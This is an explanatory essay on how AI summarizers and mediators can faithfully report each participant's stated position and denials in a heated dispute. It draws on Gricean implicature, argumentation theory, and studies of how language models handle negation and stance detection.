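# How AI summarizers and mediators can represent each person's stated position in a heated dispute

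## What a person has said, implied and not said

A faithful summary of a dispute reports each participant's stated position, meaning the view that person has put forward as their own, with its conditions and qualifications. People now hand much of this work to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which condense meetings, comment threads and public consultations. Researchers have also built LLM mediators, which join an ongoing argument and try to help the parties settle it. In either role, the system can credit someone with a view they never stated, or with one they expressly denied. Distinguishing these errors requires some terms from the philosophy of language and the study of argument.

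In an invented dispute, four people meet to discuss a plan for a bike lane on their street. Asha begins, "I am not against the bike lane. I am against losing the disabled bays outside the clinic." Ben answers, "So Asha wants to kill the lane." Carla says, "I neither support it nor oppose it until I see a traffic count." Dev speaks last, saying, "People say shopkeepers only care about parking. I never said that. I back the lane if we get loading hours."

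Suppose a summarizer reduces this to one line: "Asha and the shopkeepers oppose the lane; Carla leans against." Asha opened with a denial, an explicit statement that she does not hold a given view, so assigning her that view is misattribution. The summary repeats Ben's claim without naming him and omits Asha's real objection, which is about the disabled bays.

The summary also misrepresents Dev. He supports the lane on one condition, but the summarizer left out the condition and counted him among "the shopkeepers", which turned his support into opposition. No group of shopkeepers spoke at the meeting. The word comes from a remark that Dev repeated in order to disown it, and he never said that he keeps a shop, though "we" and "loading hours" make it likely. Carla has not taken a side yet and named the evidence she is waiting for. "Leans against" is a contextual inference, a plausible detail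 that a summarizer adds from context though nobody said it.

### Five kinds of content

| Kind of content | Definition | At the street meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Said | What the speaker's words mean in their context | Asha is against losing the disabled bays outside the clinic |
| Entailed | Whatever must be true if the speaker's words are true | Asha objects to removing at least some parking |
| Implicated | What the speaker means by saying something else, and expects hearers to work out | Asha would put up with a lane that spares the bays |
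| Inferred by a listener | A conclusion from the speaker's group, tone or background, which the speaker need not have meant | Dev keeps a shop |
| Ascribed | Another person's claim about what the speaker thinks | Asha "wants to kill the lane" |

*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) ties what a person says closely to the conventional meaning of their words, but a reader still needs some context to know what Carla said, including what "it" refers to. A person can also say something without asserting it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, a truck driver stuck in a blizzard says the weather is lovely but doesn't mean it. A stated position has to be something the speaker asserted, so a summarizer cannot simply copy sentences.

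Entailment is stricter than everyday uses of "so" suggest. Ben uses "so" to present his sentence as a consequence of Asha's, but he has to assume that the street has no room for both the lane and the bays, which she never said. Even if that is true, it follows only that meeting her objection would stop the lane, not that she wants to stop it.

Implicature is Grice's term for what a speaker conveys beyond what they say. In one of his examples, a passer-by tells a driver who has run out of petrol that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by does not say that the garage is open, but he implies that it is, because the remark would be pointless if he thought it was shut. Grice explained this with his Cooperative Principle, which holds that people generally contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires. This means being informative enough, truthful, relevant and clear. A speaker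 conversationally implicates something when hearers can presume that the speaker is cooperating, the remark fits that presumption only if the speaker believes the unspoken thing, and the speaker thinks hearers can work this out.

Asha's first sentence fits the pattern, since it implies that she would accept a lane that spares the bays. She could have objected only to losing the bays. Her remark about the lane would have little point unless she could live with some version of it, and she did nothing to stop the others from thinking that she could.

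Asha could still withdraw that implication. If she went on, "I might vote against it even with the bays kept, I haven't decided," she would not contradict herself. Grice explains that an implicature rests on the assumption that the speaker is cooperating, which a speaker can opt out of, and that what someone says can be true while what they implicate is false. *On explicatures, cancellability and cancellation* (Walczak, 2016) sets out the resulting test, which is whether the speaker can add "but not that" or "I do not mean to imply that" without contradiction. The passer-by can add that the garage is closed, but Asha cannot add that she is happy to lose the bays, because that would contradict what she said. Context can also cancel an implicature, as when the person asking about the garage only wants to know where it is.

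Before writing each line, a summarizer could check whether the person could deny it without contradicting what they said. When Dev says "I back the lane if we get loading hours", he leaves open what he will do without them. Many listeners will hear "only if", and Dev may well mean that, but he could add "and I'd probably back it anyway" without contradicting himself. "Dev opposes the lane unless it comes with loading hours" therefore goes beyond his stated position in two ways, by reading "if" as "only if" and by treating a lack of support as opposition.

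Passing the cancellation test doesn't prove that something was implied rather than said. Walczak points out that Grice himself regarded the test only as evidence, and some content very close to the literal words also passes. For example, "Tom and Jane are married" suggests that they are married to each other, and a speaker can cancel that suggestion. A deeper problem is that Gricean reasoning can support inferences the speaker never intended. Hearers usually gather from "some athletes smoke" that not all do, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same steps would "prove" that the speaker denies that several do, which almost nobody means. The reasoning looks convincing mainly to someone who already knows what the speaker meant. A summarizer that infers a speaker's unspoken view this way can therefore produce a plausible argument that the speaker holds a position they don't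 hold.

Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, turned implicature and cancellation into a test for LLMs. They describe the common ground of a conversation as a function G, which gives each belief b a probability according to how strongly the participants mutually hold it, given the context c and the utterances so far. An utterance u implicates b when

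G(b | c, u) > G(not b | c, u)

and a further utterance u′ cancels b when it lowers that probability:

G(b | c, u, u′) < G(b | c, u)

On this definition, a remark only has to make an implied belief less likely to cancel it. The researchers assembled 271 items, had trained linguists check them, and asked 90 people to rate how likely each implied belief was with or without the cancelling remark. Some items come from real conversations. "We're close to the golf course" suggests that the family plays golf near home, but that becomes less likely when the speaker adds that the house is taking up their time.

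The strongest models in the test, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, matched people at recognizing what "some" implies and what newspaper passages imply. Models struggled to beat chance on implicatures from real conversations, where they also found it hardest to update after an implicature was cancelled. Only 50 items came from real conversations, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In a control experiment, models in many cases picked the right implied belief without seeing the context or the utterance, which suggests they were partly guessing from what is usually true. At the street meeting, a guess like that would easily produce "shopkeepers oppose the bike lane".

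Hearers often infer what the speaker implied, but a transcript does not always show whether they did. If Carla sighed before asking for a traffic count, Ben may take the sigh as opposition, and perhaps she meant him to. A careful summarizer leaves such an interpretation out or reports it as an interpretation. Ben did claim that Asha wants to kill the lane, however, so "Ben thinks that Asha wants to kill the lane" is an accurate report of Ben's view, though not necessarily of Asha's.

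### What a speaker answers for

Grice studied how people understand one another, while theorists of argument have asked what a speaker can be held to afterwards. Charles Hamblin proposed in 1970 that each participant in a dialogue has a commitment set, a list of statements that changes with the participant's moves. *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* (Walton, 1993) presents an account, developed with Erik Krabbe, in which commitment depends on what a person has said and done in the exchange and is not a state of mind. Asha is committed to her statement "I am not against the bike lane" even if she privately loathes cyclists, and her neighbours may remind her of it when the vote comes.

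Some statements commit a speaker to more than others. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, distinguishes assertions, which speakers must defend if challenged, from mere concessions, which they let the other side use without agreeing to defend them. Suppose a cyclist presses Asha and she replies, "Fine, the street is dangerous." Summarizing this as "Asha argues that the street is dangerous" would give her a burden of proof she never took on, which Krabbe counts as a subtle straw man. In a negotiation, Walton writes, a concession is a sacrifice made to get something in return, so an offer to give up two parking spaces does not amount to saying that the street has too many.

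Carla also fits into Krabbe's simplest kind of dispute, in which one party is committed to a thesis and the other doubts it without being committed to the thesis being false. A summarizer that sorts people only into "for" and "against" cannot represent her position.

Speakers also withdraw commitments. Krabbe treats this as a normal part of reasonable discussion. In his account, a speaker who gives up one reason also gives up the whole argument that depended on it, though not necessarily the conclusion. If Asha first claims that the clinic has no other step-free entrance and later drops the point, a summary should not list it among her reasons. Dev instead denies that he ever made a statement, which is different from withdrawing it.

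Some evidence suggests that people's priorities, or at least their reports of them, shift. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), participants in a simulated dispute divided 100 points among the issues beforehand and restated their preferences afterwards. The two rankings agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.58. Some of the difference may be due to carelessness rather than a change of mind, but a summarizer should still record when a person took a position.

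Researchers disagree about whether people are also accountable for what they only imply. Some have held that listeners attribute stronger commitment to explicit statements. Bonalumi, Scott-Phillips and colleagues (2020), in *Commitment and communication*, challenge that view with theoretical arguments and three studies of promises. Even if they are right, a summarizer would still do better to write "Asha suggested that she could accept a lane that spares the bays" than "Asha supports a lane that spares the bays", because a reader of the second sentence cannot tell that she only implied this and could have denied meaning it without contradicting herself.

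A person's position is also different from their motive for holding it. Walton approvingly cites the advice of the argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst that analysts should deal with the opinions people express and not primarily with the motives underneath. "Shopkeepers only care about parking" would be a claim about motive even if every shopkeeper on the street had asked for parking. Ben's remark presents a possible consequence of Asha's position as her aim. A transcript also rarely shows whether someone is sincere.

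Ben might object that this protects pretexts, since Asha may really want to kill the lane and be using the bays as a respectable excuse. Walton and Krabbe distinguish "light-side" commitments, which speakers openly take on, from "dark-side" ones, which others can only surmise from a speaker's background or behaviour. Walton's example is the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that proposed a large expansion of national health care. Critics replied that real conservatives ought to oppose this, and defenders answered that conservatism has room for compassion. The critics had fair grounds for raising the matter, but the foundation's being conservative did not establish what it thought. Walton suggests asking, "Are you committed to this or not?" A summarizer with a finished transcript usually cannot ask, but it can report Ben's suspicion under Ben's name, next to what Asha said.

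### How a language model writes a summary

An LLM writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The software gives the model the transcript and an instruction, such as "summarize each person's view". The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training on huge amounts of text, and then on examples and ratings of good answers, has shaped those probabilities. Unless a developer adds them, the procedure has no commitment set and no step that checks Asha's own line before the model writes a sentence about Asha.

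The input format can make it harder for a model to track who said what. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, explains that standard chat templates put all human input into a single "user" role. When someone pastes in a record of the street meeting, the model therefore receives the four speakers' words as one user's message, with their names as ordinary text. The reviewed studies describe assistants that misidentified speakers or merged the beliefs of several participants.

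Extractive summaries, which copy passages from the source, can avoid some of the errors that abstractive summaries introduce by using new wording. But people who share a background leave things out and say "him" or "this team", so an outside reader needs someone to fill in the references. For that reason, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What Are They Talking About?*, treat summaries of opinions as inherently abstractive. They tested twelve LLMs, current in January 2025, on 100 two-person discussions of news articles. Even the most advanced models conveyed only about 72 percent of the opinions that experts had marked. Most failures involved references that the model left unclear or resolved wrongly. In every model's standard run, under 3 percent of the failures came from assigning an opinion to the wrong person.

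That last figure is less reassuring than it looks, because each discussion had only two participants, and they weren't arguing over who had said what. The scoring also started from the opinions people had expressed and checked whether the summary covered them. Zhou and colleagues judged it infeasible to list all the wrong opinions a model might add, so the scoring could miss an invented view that appeared alongside a correct one. The models are nearly two years old, and newer ones may well miss less, but the same scoring could still overlook views they invented.

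### Summarizing and mediating

*A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (2025) defines mediation as a process in which a neutral third party helps disputants reach a voluntary agreement without imposing a decision. The mediator typically builds trust, hears each side, sorts out the issues, and then helps the parties produce and refine options and close the mediation. Restating positions is nearly all of a summarizer's task, but it is just one of 30 kinds of mediator speech act in a catalogue that the framework cites.

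The mediator may also do things that would be faults in a summarizer. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) divides an LLM mediator's work in online flame wars into judging and steering. In judging, the model identifies unfair claims and emotional triggers and assesses how fair and relevant the arguments are. In steering, it writes a message meant to lower hostility and guide people toward a resolution. *ProMediate* (2025) gives its mediator agent several styles, including one that reframes statements and one that points out weaknesses in a party's case. A mediator told to reframe might say to the street meeting, "It sounds as though Asha and the cyclists both want people to get here safely." If that is wrong, Asha can object immediately. The same sentence in the minutes would credit her with a view she never stated, and she might not read it for a week.

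Mediators can also use information from outside the conversation. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, the mediators could see the preferences each side had entered, and after every utterance they decided whether to step in, aiming for an agreement that benefited both sides. A summarizer would misreport the dispute if it presented those preferences as things people had said.

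Some systems combine what a person said and what the system inferred in one report. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), an LLM talks to a roommate before mediation, and a second step produces a one-page report for the human mediator. The report ranks the roommate's preferences on chores, guests and quiet hours, describes their negotiation style and trust in the process, and draws on the output of a prediction module. This may help the mediator prepare, but the prompt includes no instruction to mark which entries the roommate stated and which the system inferred.

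### Why heat makes the task harder

Walton describes the quarrel as a type of dialogue with high emotion and almost no rules, in which each side tries to attack the other verbally. A reasonable discussion can slide into one. Listeners work out implicatures, the things a speaker implies without saying, by first presuming that the speaker is cooperating, and a quarrel weakens that presumption. Grice admitted that quarrelling fits poorly with one basis he had considered for it. Yet uncooperative speakers still imply things. A defendant whom the prosecutor asks about the bank may answer that he took his mother to the hospital that day, and the jury will understand that he is denying he was at the bank. A summarizer of a heated exchange therefore cannot ignore implied meaning, but has a weaker basis for inferring it.

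Interruptions cut off the parts of a position that tend to come last. If Ben had cut in a few words earlier, the transcript would read "I am not against the bike lane. I am against", followed by Ben's version of the rest. If someone had cut Dev off after "I back the lane", his support would look unconditional.

Sarcasm reverses the literal meaning of the words. Grice's example is a man who says "X is a fine friend" about someone who has just betrayed him, to people who know of the betrayal. Tone of voice often signals sarcasm, but a written transcript doesn't record tone. If Ben told Carla, "Sure, let's count cars for another ten years," a summarizer that took him literally would report that he supports more study.

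Opponents' paraphrases cause a subtler problem, because people in a quarrel respond to the version they heard last. Suppose three others respond to Ben's claim that Asha wants to kill the lane. One agrees, one asks why she wants to, and one says that killing it would be a disgrace. Counting Ben's, the transcript now contains four remarks that treat Asha as an opponent of the lane and only one, her own, that says she is not against it. A summarizer that treats repetition as a sign of importance will report that she opposes the lane.

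## What an explicit denial settles, and how language models handle negation

A summarizer should give more weight to Asha's own sentence, "I am not against the bike lane," than to Ben's account of her position, no matter how many people at the street meeting repeat his account, because only she can state her position. How much her denial settles depends on what kind of denial it is.

### Kinds of denial

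In the table below, the lines about the label, the no vote and the step-free entrance are additions to the meeting.

| Kind of denial | Example | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat denial | Carla: "I neither support it nor oppose it" | Neither side is her stated position | What she will think after a traffic count |
| Correction ("not X but Y") | Asha: "I am not against the bike lane. I am against losing the disabled bays" | Her objection is to losing the bays | Whether she would vote for a lane that spares them |
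| Denial of having said something | Dev: "I never said that" | He does not accept the remark about shopkeepers as his | Whether he agrees with it |
| Refusal of a label | Asha: "Don't call me anti-cyclist" | She rejects the word | Which of the views that Ben means by the word she holds |
| Refusal of an implication | Dev: "I'm not saying I'd vote no without loading hours" | He has not threatened a no vote | How he would vote |
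| Retraction | Asha: "I said the clinic has no other step-free entrance. I take that back" | She no longer puts the claim forward | Whether she has other reasons for keeping the bays |

A flat denial rules out less than people tend to assume. Carla denied both opposing the lane and supporting it, so "not against" cannot simply mean "for". But some negative sentences in English do imply a positive claim. Someone who says "I don't think the lane is safe" nearly always means that the lane is unsafe, although the sentence literally means only that they lack the belief that it is safe. A summarizer that writes "thinks the lane is unsafe" will usually be right about that speaker. If it takes the same step with Asha and writes "supports the lane", it attributes a position to her that she did not state.

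In most corrections, the speaker states their position in the second half, as Asha did. But people use the same pattern to say that a word is too weak. If Asha had said, "I'm not worried about the bays, I'm furious about them," then "Asha is not worried about the bays" would badly mislead readers, even though she said those words.

Dev's "I never said that" is a claim about the record, so a transcript can confirm or refute it, unlike a claim about what someone privately thinks. Dev had not spoken earlier in the meeting, so his denial is accurate as far as the transcript goes. It would still be a mistake to write that he disagrees with the remark, because he may believe that most shopkeepers care only about parking and resent having the line attributed to him.

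Labels mix a description with a judgement. If Ben calls Asha anti-cyclist because she wants the bays kept, she can reject the label and still hold every view he had in mind. A summarizer can safely write that Asha rejects the description "anti-cyclist", but it would be false to write that she denies having any objection to the plan.

A speaker who retracts a claim has not asserted the opposite. If Asha retracts her claim that the clinic has no other step-free entrance, it would be wrong to write "Asha says that the clinic has another step-free entrance", because she may have only been unsure.

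### Why the summary should report the denial

The argument for reporting a denial, and for crediting the contrary charge to whoever makes it, has three premises.

1. The task is to report what the participants said.
2. Asha said that she is not against the lane, and Ben said that she wants to kill it.
3. A summarizer that writes "Asha opposes the lane" as plain fact has decided that her denial was insincere or mistaken.

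Reporting what people said does not involve deciding who is sincere. A faithful summary would therefore read, "Asha said she is not against the lane but objects to losing the disabled bays. Ben said Asha wants to kill the lane."

The premise about sincerity applies in Asha's favour too. Writing "Asha is not against the lane" as fact endorses her denial, whereas "Asha said that she is not against the lane" only reports it. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for classifying errors in dialogue summaries, has a category for this called viewpoint distortion. A summary contains the error if any sentence comes from a narrator outside the conversation who assumes that what the speakers said is correct, or that the things they described happened.

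Language models make this error. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of how models answer questions about documents, found that they rarely invented facts or numbers. They more often turned attributed opinions into plain statements. A senator's opinion from a hearing, for example, became an uncontested statement about the dangers of TikTok. Even when models hedged with phrases like "is seen as", they did not say who held the view. "Asha is seen as an opponent of the lane" would likewise hide that the view is Ben's.

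A summary doesn't have to include Asha's denial just because she said it, since a short summary leaves out most of what people said. But if the summary mentions Ben's charge, it needs her denial beside it. A summarizer writing two-line minutes could omit both and report only that Asha wants to keep the disabled bays, which is her actual objection and probably more useful to the council.

A council officer preparing for a vote may want a forecast of who is likely to object, and tone, background and past behaviour are all fair evidence for that. But Asha would have good reason to complain if her neighbours received the forecast labelled as a summary of what she said.

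### Four hard cases

Suppose Ben says, "I'm not against keeping the disabled bays. I just want every parking space on this street gone." Disabled bays are parking spaces, so his demand entails losing them. This inference needs no extra premise, unlike his claim that Asha wants to kill the lane. Reporting only the denial would be as selective as reporting only the demand, so the summarizer can give both. It can also add that "every parking space" would include the disabled bays, which comments on the meaning of Ben's words and not on his honesty. It should not say "Ben opposes the disabled bays", because people use "every" loosely and he may have been thinking of ordinary spaces, which a mediator can ask him about.

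Coded language, which sounds harmless to most listeners but carries a second message for some, further challenges the premise that the task is to report what people said. A fifth resident might say, "I've nothing against the people in the new flats. I just want this to stay a family street." Some neighbours would hear a worry about traffic, and others would hear a complaint about who has moved in. Any paraphrase picks one of these readings. "Wants the street to stay quiet" leaves out the possible complaint, while "does not want the new tenants" attributes it to the speaker based on a guess. The summarizer does better to quote the exact words and, if Carla objected to them at the meeting, to report what she took them to mean and attribute that reading to her.

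The drawback is that if nobody objects, the phrase goes into the minutes without comment, and readers from outside the neighbourhood will miss what some residents heard. An expert in coded language could explain it, but calling a phrase coded means claiming to know what the speaker meant, so the minutes should attribute the explanation to the expert.

A third difficulty arises when someone makes a bold claim, is challenged and retreats to a safer one, which is often called a motte-and-bailey move. Ben might say, "Anyone who objects to this lane is happy to see cyclists die." Carla protests, and he answers, "All I said was that safety matters." His answer denies that he said anything more, and his first statement shows that this is false. A summarizer can make this clear without judging his sincerity if it gives both statements in order. Keeping only the safe one would make Ben look moderate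 and Carla look as though she had lost her temper over nothing, while keeping only the bold one would hold him to a claim he may have abandoned. If he had said "I went too far" instead, that would have been a retraction, and the summary should credit him with it.

Finally, evidence against a denial may come from outside the conversation. Suppose that two years ago Asha voted against a bike lane on the next street. Her denial is in the present tense and concerns this lane, so the vote doesn't contradict it. She may have changed her mind, or the earlier plan may have removed some disabled bays. If she had said, "I have never opposed a bike lane," the vote would contradict her. In either case, if Ben brings up the vote at the meeting, the summary can report it as his point, with the date and Asha's answer. If nobody brings it up, a summarizer that finds the vote and adds it is investigating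 Asha rather than summarizing the meeting.

### Does this launder insincere denials?

A critic could accept all of this and still object that reporting every denial gives liars an advantage, because denials are easy to make and the summarizer treats sincere and insincere ones alike. A speaker can insult their neighbors, add "I'm not prejudiced", and have an official-looking record repeat the disclaimer. People who attended can judge the speaker for themselves, but the summary is meant for people who read only the summary, and they can't.

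A summarizer can report a denial faithfully and still set it beside the person's conflicting statements, quoting each with its time. For example, it could write, "At 7.10 Ben said that anyone who objects is happy to see cyclists die. At 7.25 he said, 'All I said was that safety matters.'" This doesn't flatter Ben, but it contains nothing that he could call unfair. Readers who see both statements can still conclude that he was dishonest, whereas readers who see only "Asha opposes the lane" can't discover that she denied it. That difference seems to me a decisive reason to report denials.

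Side-by-side quotation can be unfair, because someone has to choose which statements go next to a denial. If a summarizer puts an old vote next to Asha's denial but nothing next to Ben's, it casts doubt only on hers. It has to look for conflicts in everyone's remarks or in nobody's. The statements it pairs also have to actually conflict, not just seem at odds. Quotation also takes up space, so a very short summary may have to leave out both the charge and the denial.

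### How models answer questions that contain "not"

All of this assumes that the summarizer keeps the word "not". If a model drops it, the summary attributes to Asha the view she denied. Researchers have studied negation in language models mainly by asking the models questions, which is a different task from summarizing an argument.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built pairs of questions that differ only in a negation, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" They drew the questions from six existing benchmarks covering facts, logical reasoning and images, and negated them with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". After they removed questions that were ungrammatical, ambiguous or did not cleanly negate the original, 105,048 pairs remained.

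When eight models were given negated versions of questions they had answered correctly, they repeated their original answers in 37 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40 percent. The rate depended heavily on the material. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in about 26 percent of cases on one set of questions about images, and in 65 percent on a set of reasoning problems called SynthWorlds.

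Models repeated their original answer more often when they had given it a higher probability. If the same holds for summaries, a model is most likely to misreport a denial when it would otherwise have predicted that the person held the denied view.

People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model may respond as if the "not" were a typo. The test therefore probably overstates how often models would ignore a denial in ordinary conversation. The grading looks sound, although the grader, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the models tested. In a sample of another model's answers, it agreed with human graders on 98 percent of the judgements about repetition.

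The wording of a negation also affects how accurately models handle it. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models short inference problems with yes-or-no answers, mostly with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Some questions began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", and others "Is it not correct that" or "Is it not valid to conclude that". Accuracy averaged 52 percent with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 34 percent with "not". For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 78.5 to 17.5 percent.

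Much of that gap may come from the wording of the question rather than the models. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that Savir will probably be there?" invites the listener to agree, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" to 84.5 percent of the "not" questions. Hasan and colleagues also note this ambiguity. It matters in a dispute, where people often ask each other leading questions. If Ben asks, "Isn't it true that you're against the lane?" and Asha says "No," she has denied opposing it. If he asks, "Do you not support the lane?" the same "No" most likely means that she doesn't support it. A summarizer has to work out what each answer denies before it can report the denial.

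Models do much better when the prompt specifies what "not" means. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, tested this with logic puzzles whose answers depend on how one reads a negation. Under one reading, anything the rules don't establish counts as false. Another reading allows a third verdict, "undefined". Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every puzzle in the main test correctly when told which reading to use. Three smaller open models scored between 31 and 74 percent depending on the reading, and they often changed their answers when the researchers only reordered the rules.

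Summarizers face a similar choice between readings. Dev neither said nor denied that he keeps a shop, so the transcript leaves the question open. A summarizer that treats every unestablished claim as false would write that Dev is not a shopkeeper, and a careless one might even write that he denies being one. The perfect scores suggest that strong models can distinguish unestablished claims from denied ones when instructed to, although the puzzles consist of short, explicit rules, unlike a quarrel.

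### What "not" does inside a model

A model may take a negation into account and still answer a negated question wrongly. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and the same prompt with "not" added. For each pair, they compared two possible next words, one correct for the plain prompt and the other for the negated one. The models ranked the correct word higher for 92 to 97 percent of the plain prompts, but only 45 to 58 percent of the negated ones.

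The researchers then asked whether "not" had moved the scores in the right direction, even where it had not changed the winner. Let D be the score of the word that fits the negated prompt minus the score of the word that fits the plain one. A model is sensitive to a negation if

D(negated prompt) > D(plain prompt)

and the six models met this condition for 95 to 98 percent of the pairs. They almost always registered the "not", and in about half of the cases it failed to change the outcome.

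Zhou and colleagues traced much of the trouble with negation to attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from earlier words to the current one. Heads in the middle layers build a representation of the negated phrase, so that "not gas" raises the score of "solid". Later heads promote words that commonly go with the phrase, whether or not a "not" precedes it, so a model may complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". When the researchers blocked heads from a chosen layer onward from getting information from earlier words, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 45 to 66 percent for Mistral-7B and from 50.5 to 68 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Those figures are for whichever layer worked best, so they somewhat overstate the method's benefit, and about a third of the answers were still wrong.

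Yoon and colleagues give a different explanation. In the models they examined, "not" has three effects. Attention heads that retrieve the original answer become less active, other heads strengthen the general category (the answer should be a city), and certain neurons promote a stock answer from that category, such as Paris. Theories of human negation hold that people use the original meaning to work out what to exclude. The models instead make the original answer less likely and the stock answer more likely, and they fail when this shift is too weak or when the stock answer is the one they should avoid.

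Measurements from Gemma 3 12B fit this account. When the question had no negation, one attention head put 36 percent of its attention on the words that identify the answer, such as "Spain". With negation, this fell to 9 percent in cases the model got right. In cases where the model repeated itself, it started at a similar level but fell only to 17 percent. Doubling the change that "not" made to the selected neurons removed about 41 percent of the repetitions.

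The two explanations differ on whether a separate shortcut overrides the negation or the negation is too weak to begin with. Both could be true, since the researchers used different prompts and mostly different models. On either account, a model can register Asha's "not" and still produce "Asha opposes the lane", because "Asha", "against" and "bike lane" occur together and support that sentence. Nobody has shown that this happens in summaries.

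### Training a stronger response to "not"

Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The method takes the change that "not" already makes to these scores and exaggerates it:

target scores = plain scores + β × (negated scores − plain scores)

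Here the plain scores come from the question without "not", the negated scores come from the question with it, and β is at least 1. When β equals 1, the target matches the model's existing behavior. The method picks the smallest β at which some other token outscores the original answer by a required margin, which grows with the model's original confidence.

Suppose the model gives Madrid 10 points and Paris 6 on the plain question, a gap of 4, and Madrid 8 and Paris 7 on the negated question. Madrid still wins, so the model gives the same answer to both. If the required margin is half the original gap, Paris has to win by 2. Setting β to 2 doubles the changes caused by the negation, which leaves Madrid with 6 points and Paris with 8. Training then moves the model toward those scores on the negated question, while a penalty limits changes to its answers to plain questions.

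The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on one of the six benchmarks. On held-out questions from that benchmark, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58 to 97 percent, and on the other five it rose from 47 to 85 percent. The average score on four tests of general ability barely changed, from 78.0 to 77.7 percent. Other training methods increased the share of changed answers by a similar or larger amount but had worse side effects. Two of them often led the model to avoid "Madrid" by giving an answer that was not a city, and ordinary fine-tuning led it to reuse a small set of alternatives.

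This may not help a summarizer. The method rewards a model for moving from the rejected answer to another one of the same kind. That is harmless for capitals, because any other city is acceptable. But when the answer is an opinion, the obvious alternative to "against" is "for", so a model that switches more readily might report that Asha supports the lane, which she didn't say either.

### Denials in real transcripts

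The closest thing to a direct test comes from medicine, where a summary that reverses a "no" can harm someone. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of primary care consultations, and at least two doctors checked every sentence against the transcript. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 contained something the transcript did not support. Of those, 56 were negation errors, which negated a clinically relevant fact, or about one for every eight notes. Most were in the treatment plan section, and they contradicted what the doctor and patient had said.

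This is partly reassuring, since fewer than one sentence in 200 had such an error, far below the failure rates on negated questions. But the category covers any wrongly negated fact, including a "yes" turned into a "no", and the study doesn't report how many patients' denials the model reversed. The researchers worked for a company that sells this kind of software, and they tested a 2023 version of GPT-4. A Japanese hospital study, *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, used the same error categories and found no negation errors among 19 unsupported statements. If negation errors had made up the same share as in the GPT-4 notes, there would have been five or six. The model or the type of document may explain the difference.

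Summaries can also leave out denials. In one of their more successful prompts, Asgari and colleagues told the model to include all important negations, such as "the patient has no fever". Compared with an earlier prompt, it cut major omissions from 24 to 10 and major unsupported statements from 4 to 1 across 25 notes. The new prompt also changed several other things, so the instruction about negations may account for only part of the improvement.

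Patients who deny having a fever also rarely face an opponent who insists that they have one. None of these studies tested a model on a transcript in which one person denies a view and others keep attributing it to them. Researchers could build such a test without much difficulty by writing pairs of disputes that differ only in whether the denial appears, varying how many opponents repeat the charge, and counting how often the summary states as fact that the person holds the denied view.

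## Detecting which side each speaker takes

A summarizer that keeps Asha's "not" still has to work out what she is for and against. Researchers call this task stance detection. A program receives a text and a target, which can be a proposal, a person or a claim, and returns one of three labels: for, against or neutral. Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, write the task as

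label = f(t, u)

where t is the target and u is the text. In a conversation, the program also needs to know who is speaking and what came before:

label = f(t, (sₙ, uₙ), Hₙ)

Here uₙ is the latest remark, sₙ is its speaker, and Hₙ is the list of earlier remarks with their speakers. The label describes only the latest remark, but the program uses Hₙ to interpret it. If Asha answers Ben, "That isn't what I said," her sentence alone doesn't show where she stands on the bike lane. But if Ben has claimed that she wants to kill it, her answer is evidence that she doesn't oppose it.

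A speaker can take a different stance toward each target, as the four people at the street meeting do.

| Speaker | The bike lane | Removing the disabled bays | Loading hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | For or neutral, but not against | Against | Doesn't say |
| Ben | Doesn't say, though most readers would guess "for" | Doesn't say | Doesn't say |
| Carla | Neutral | Doesn't say | Doesn't say |
| Dev | For, on one condition | Doesn't say | For |

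"Asha opposes the lane" names the wrong target. She does oppose something, but her stance toward the lane itself falls between the labels.

The wording of the target matters too. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, note that the same tweet can be for "legalization of abortion" and against the "pro-life movement". Asha is likewise against removing the bays and for keeping them, so a list of names under "for" and "against" has to specify what each person is for or against.

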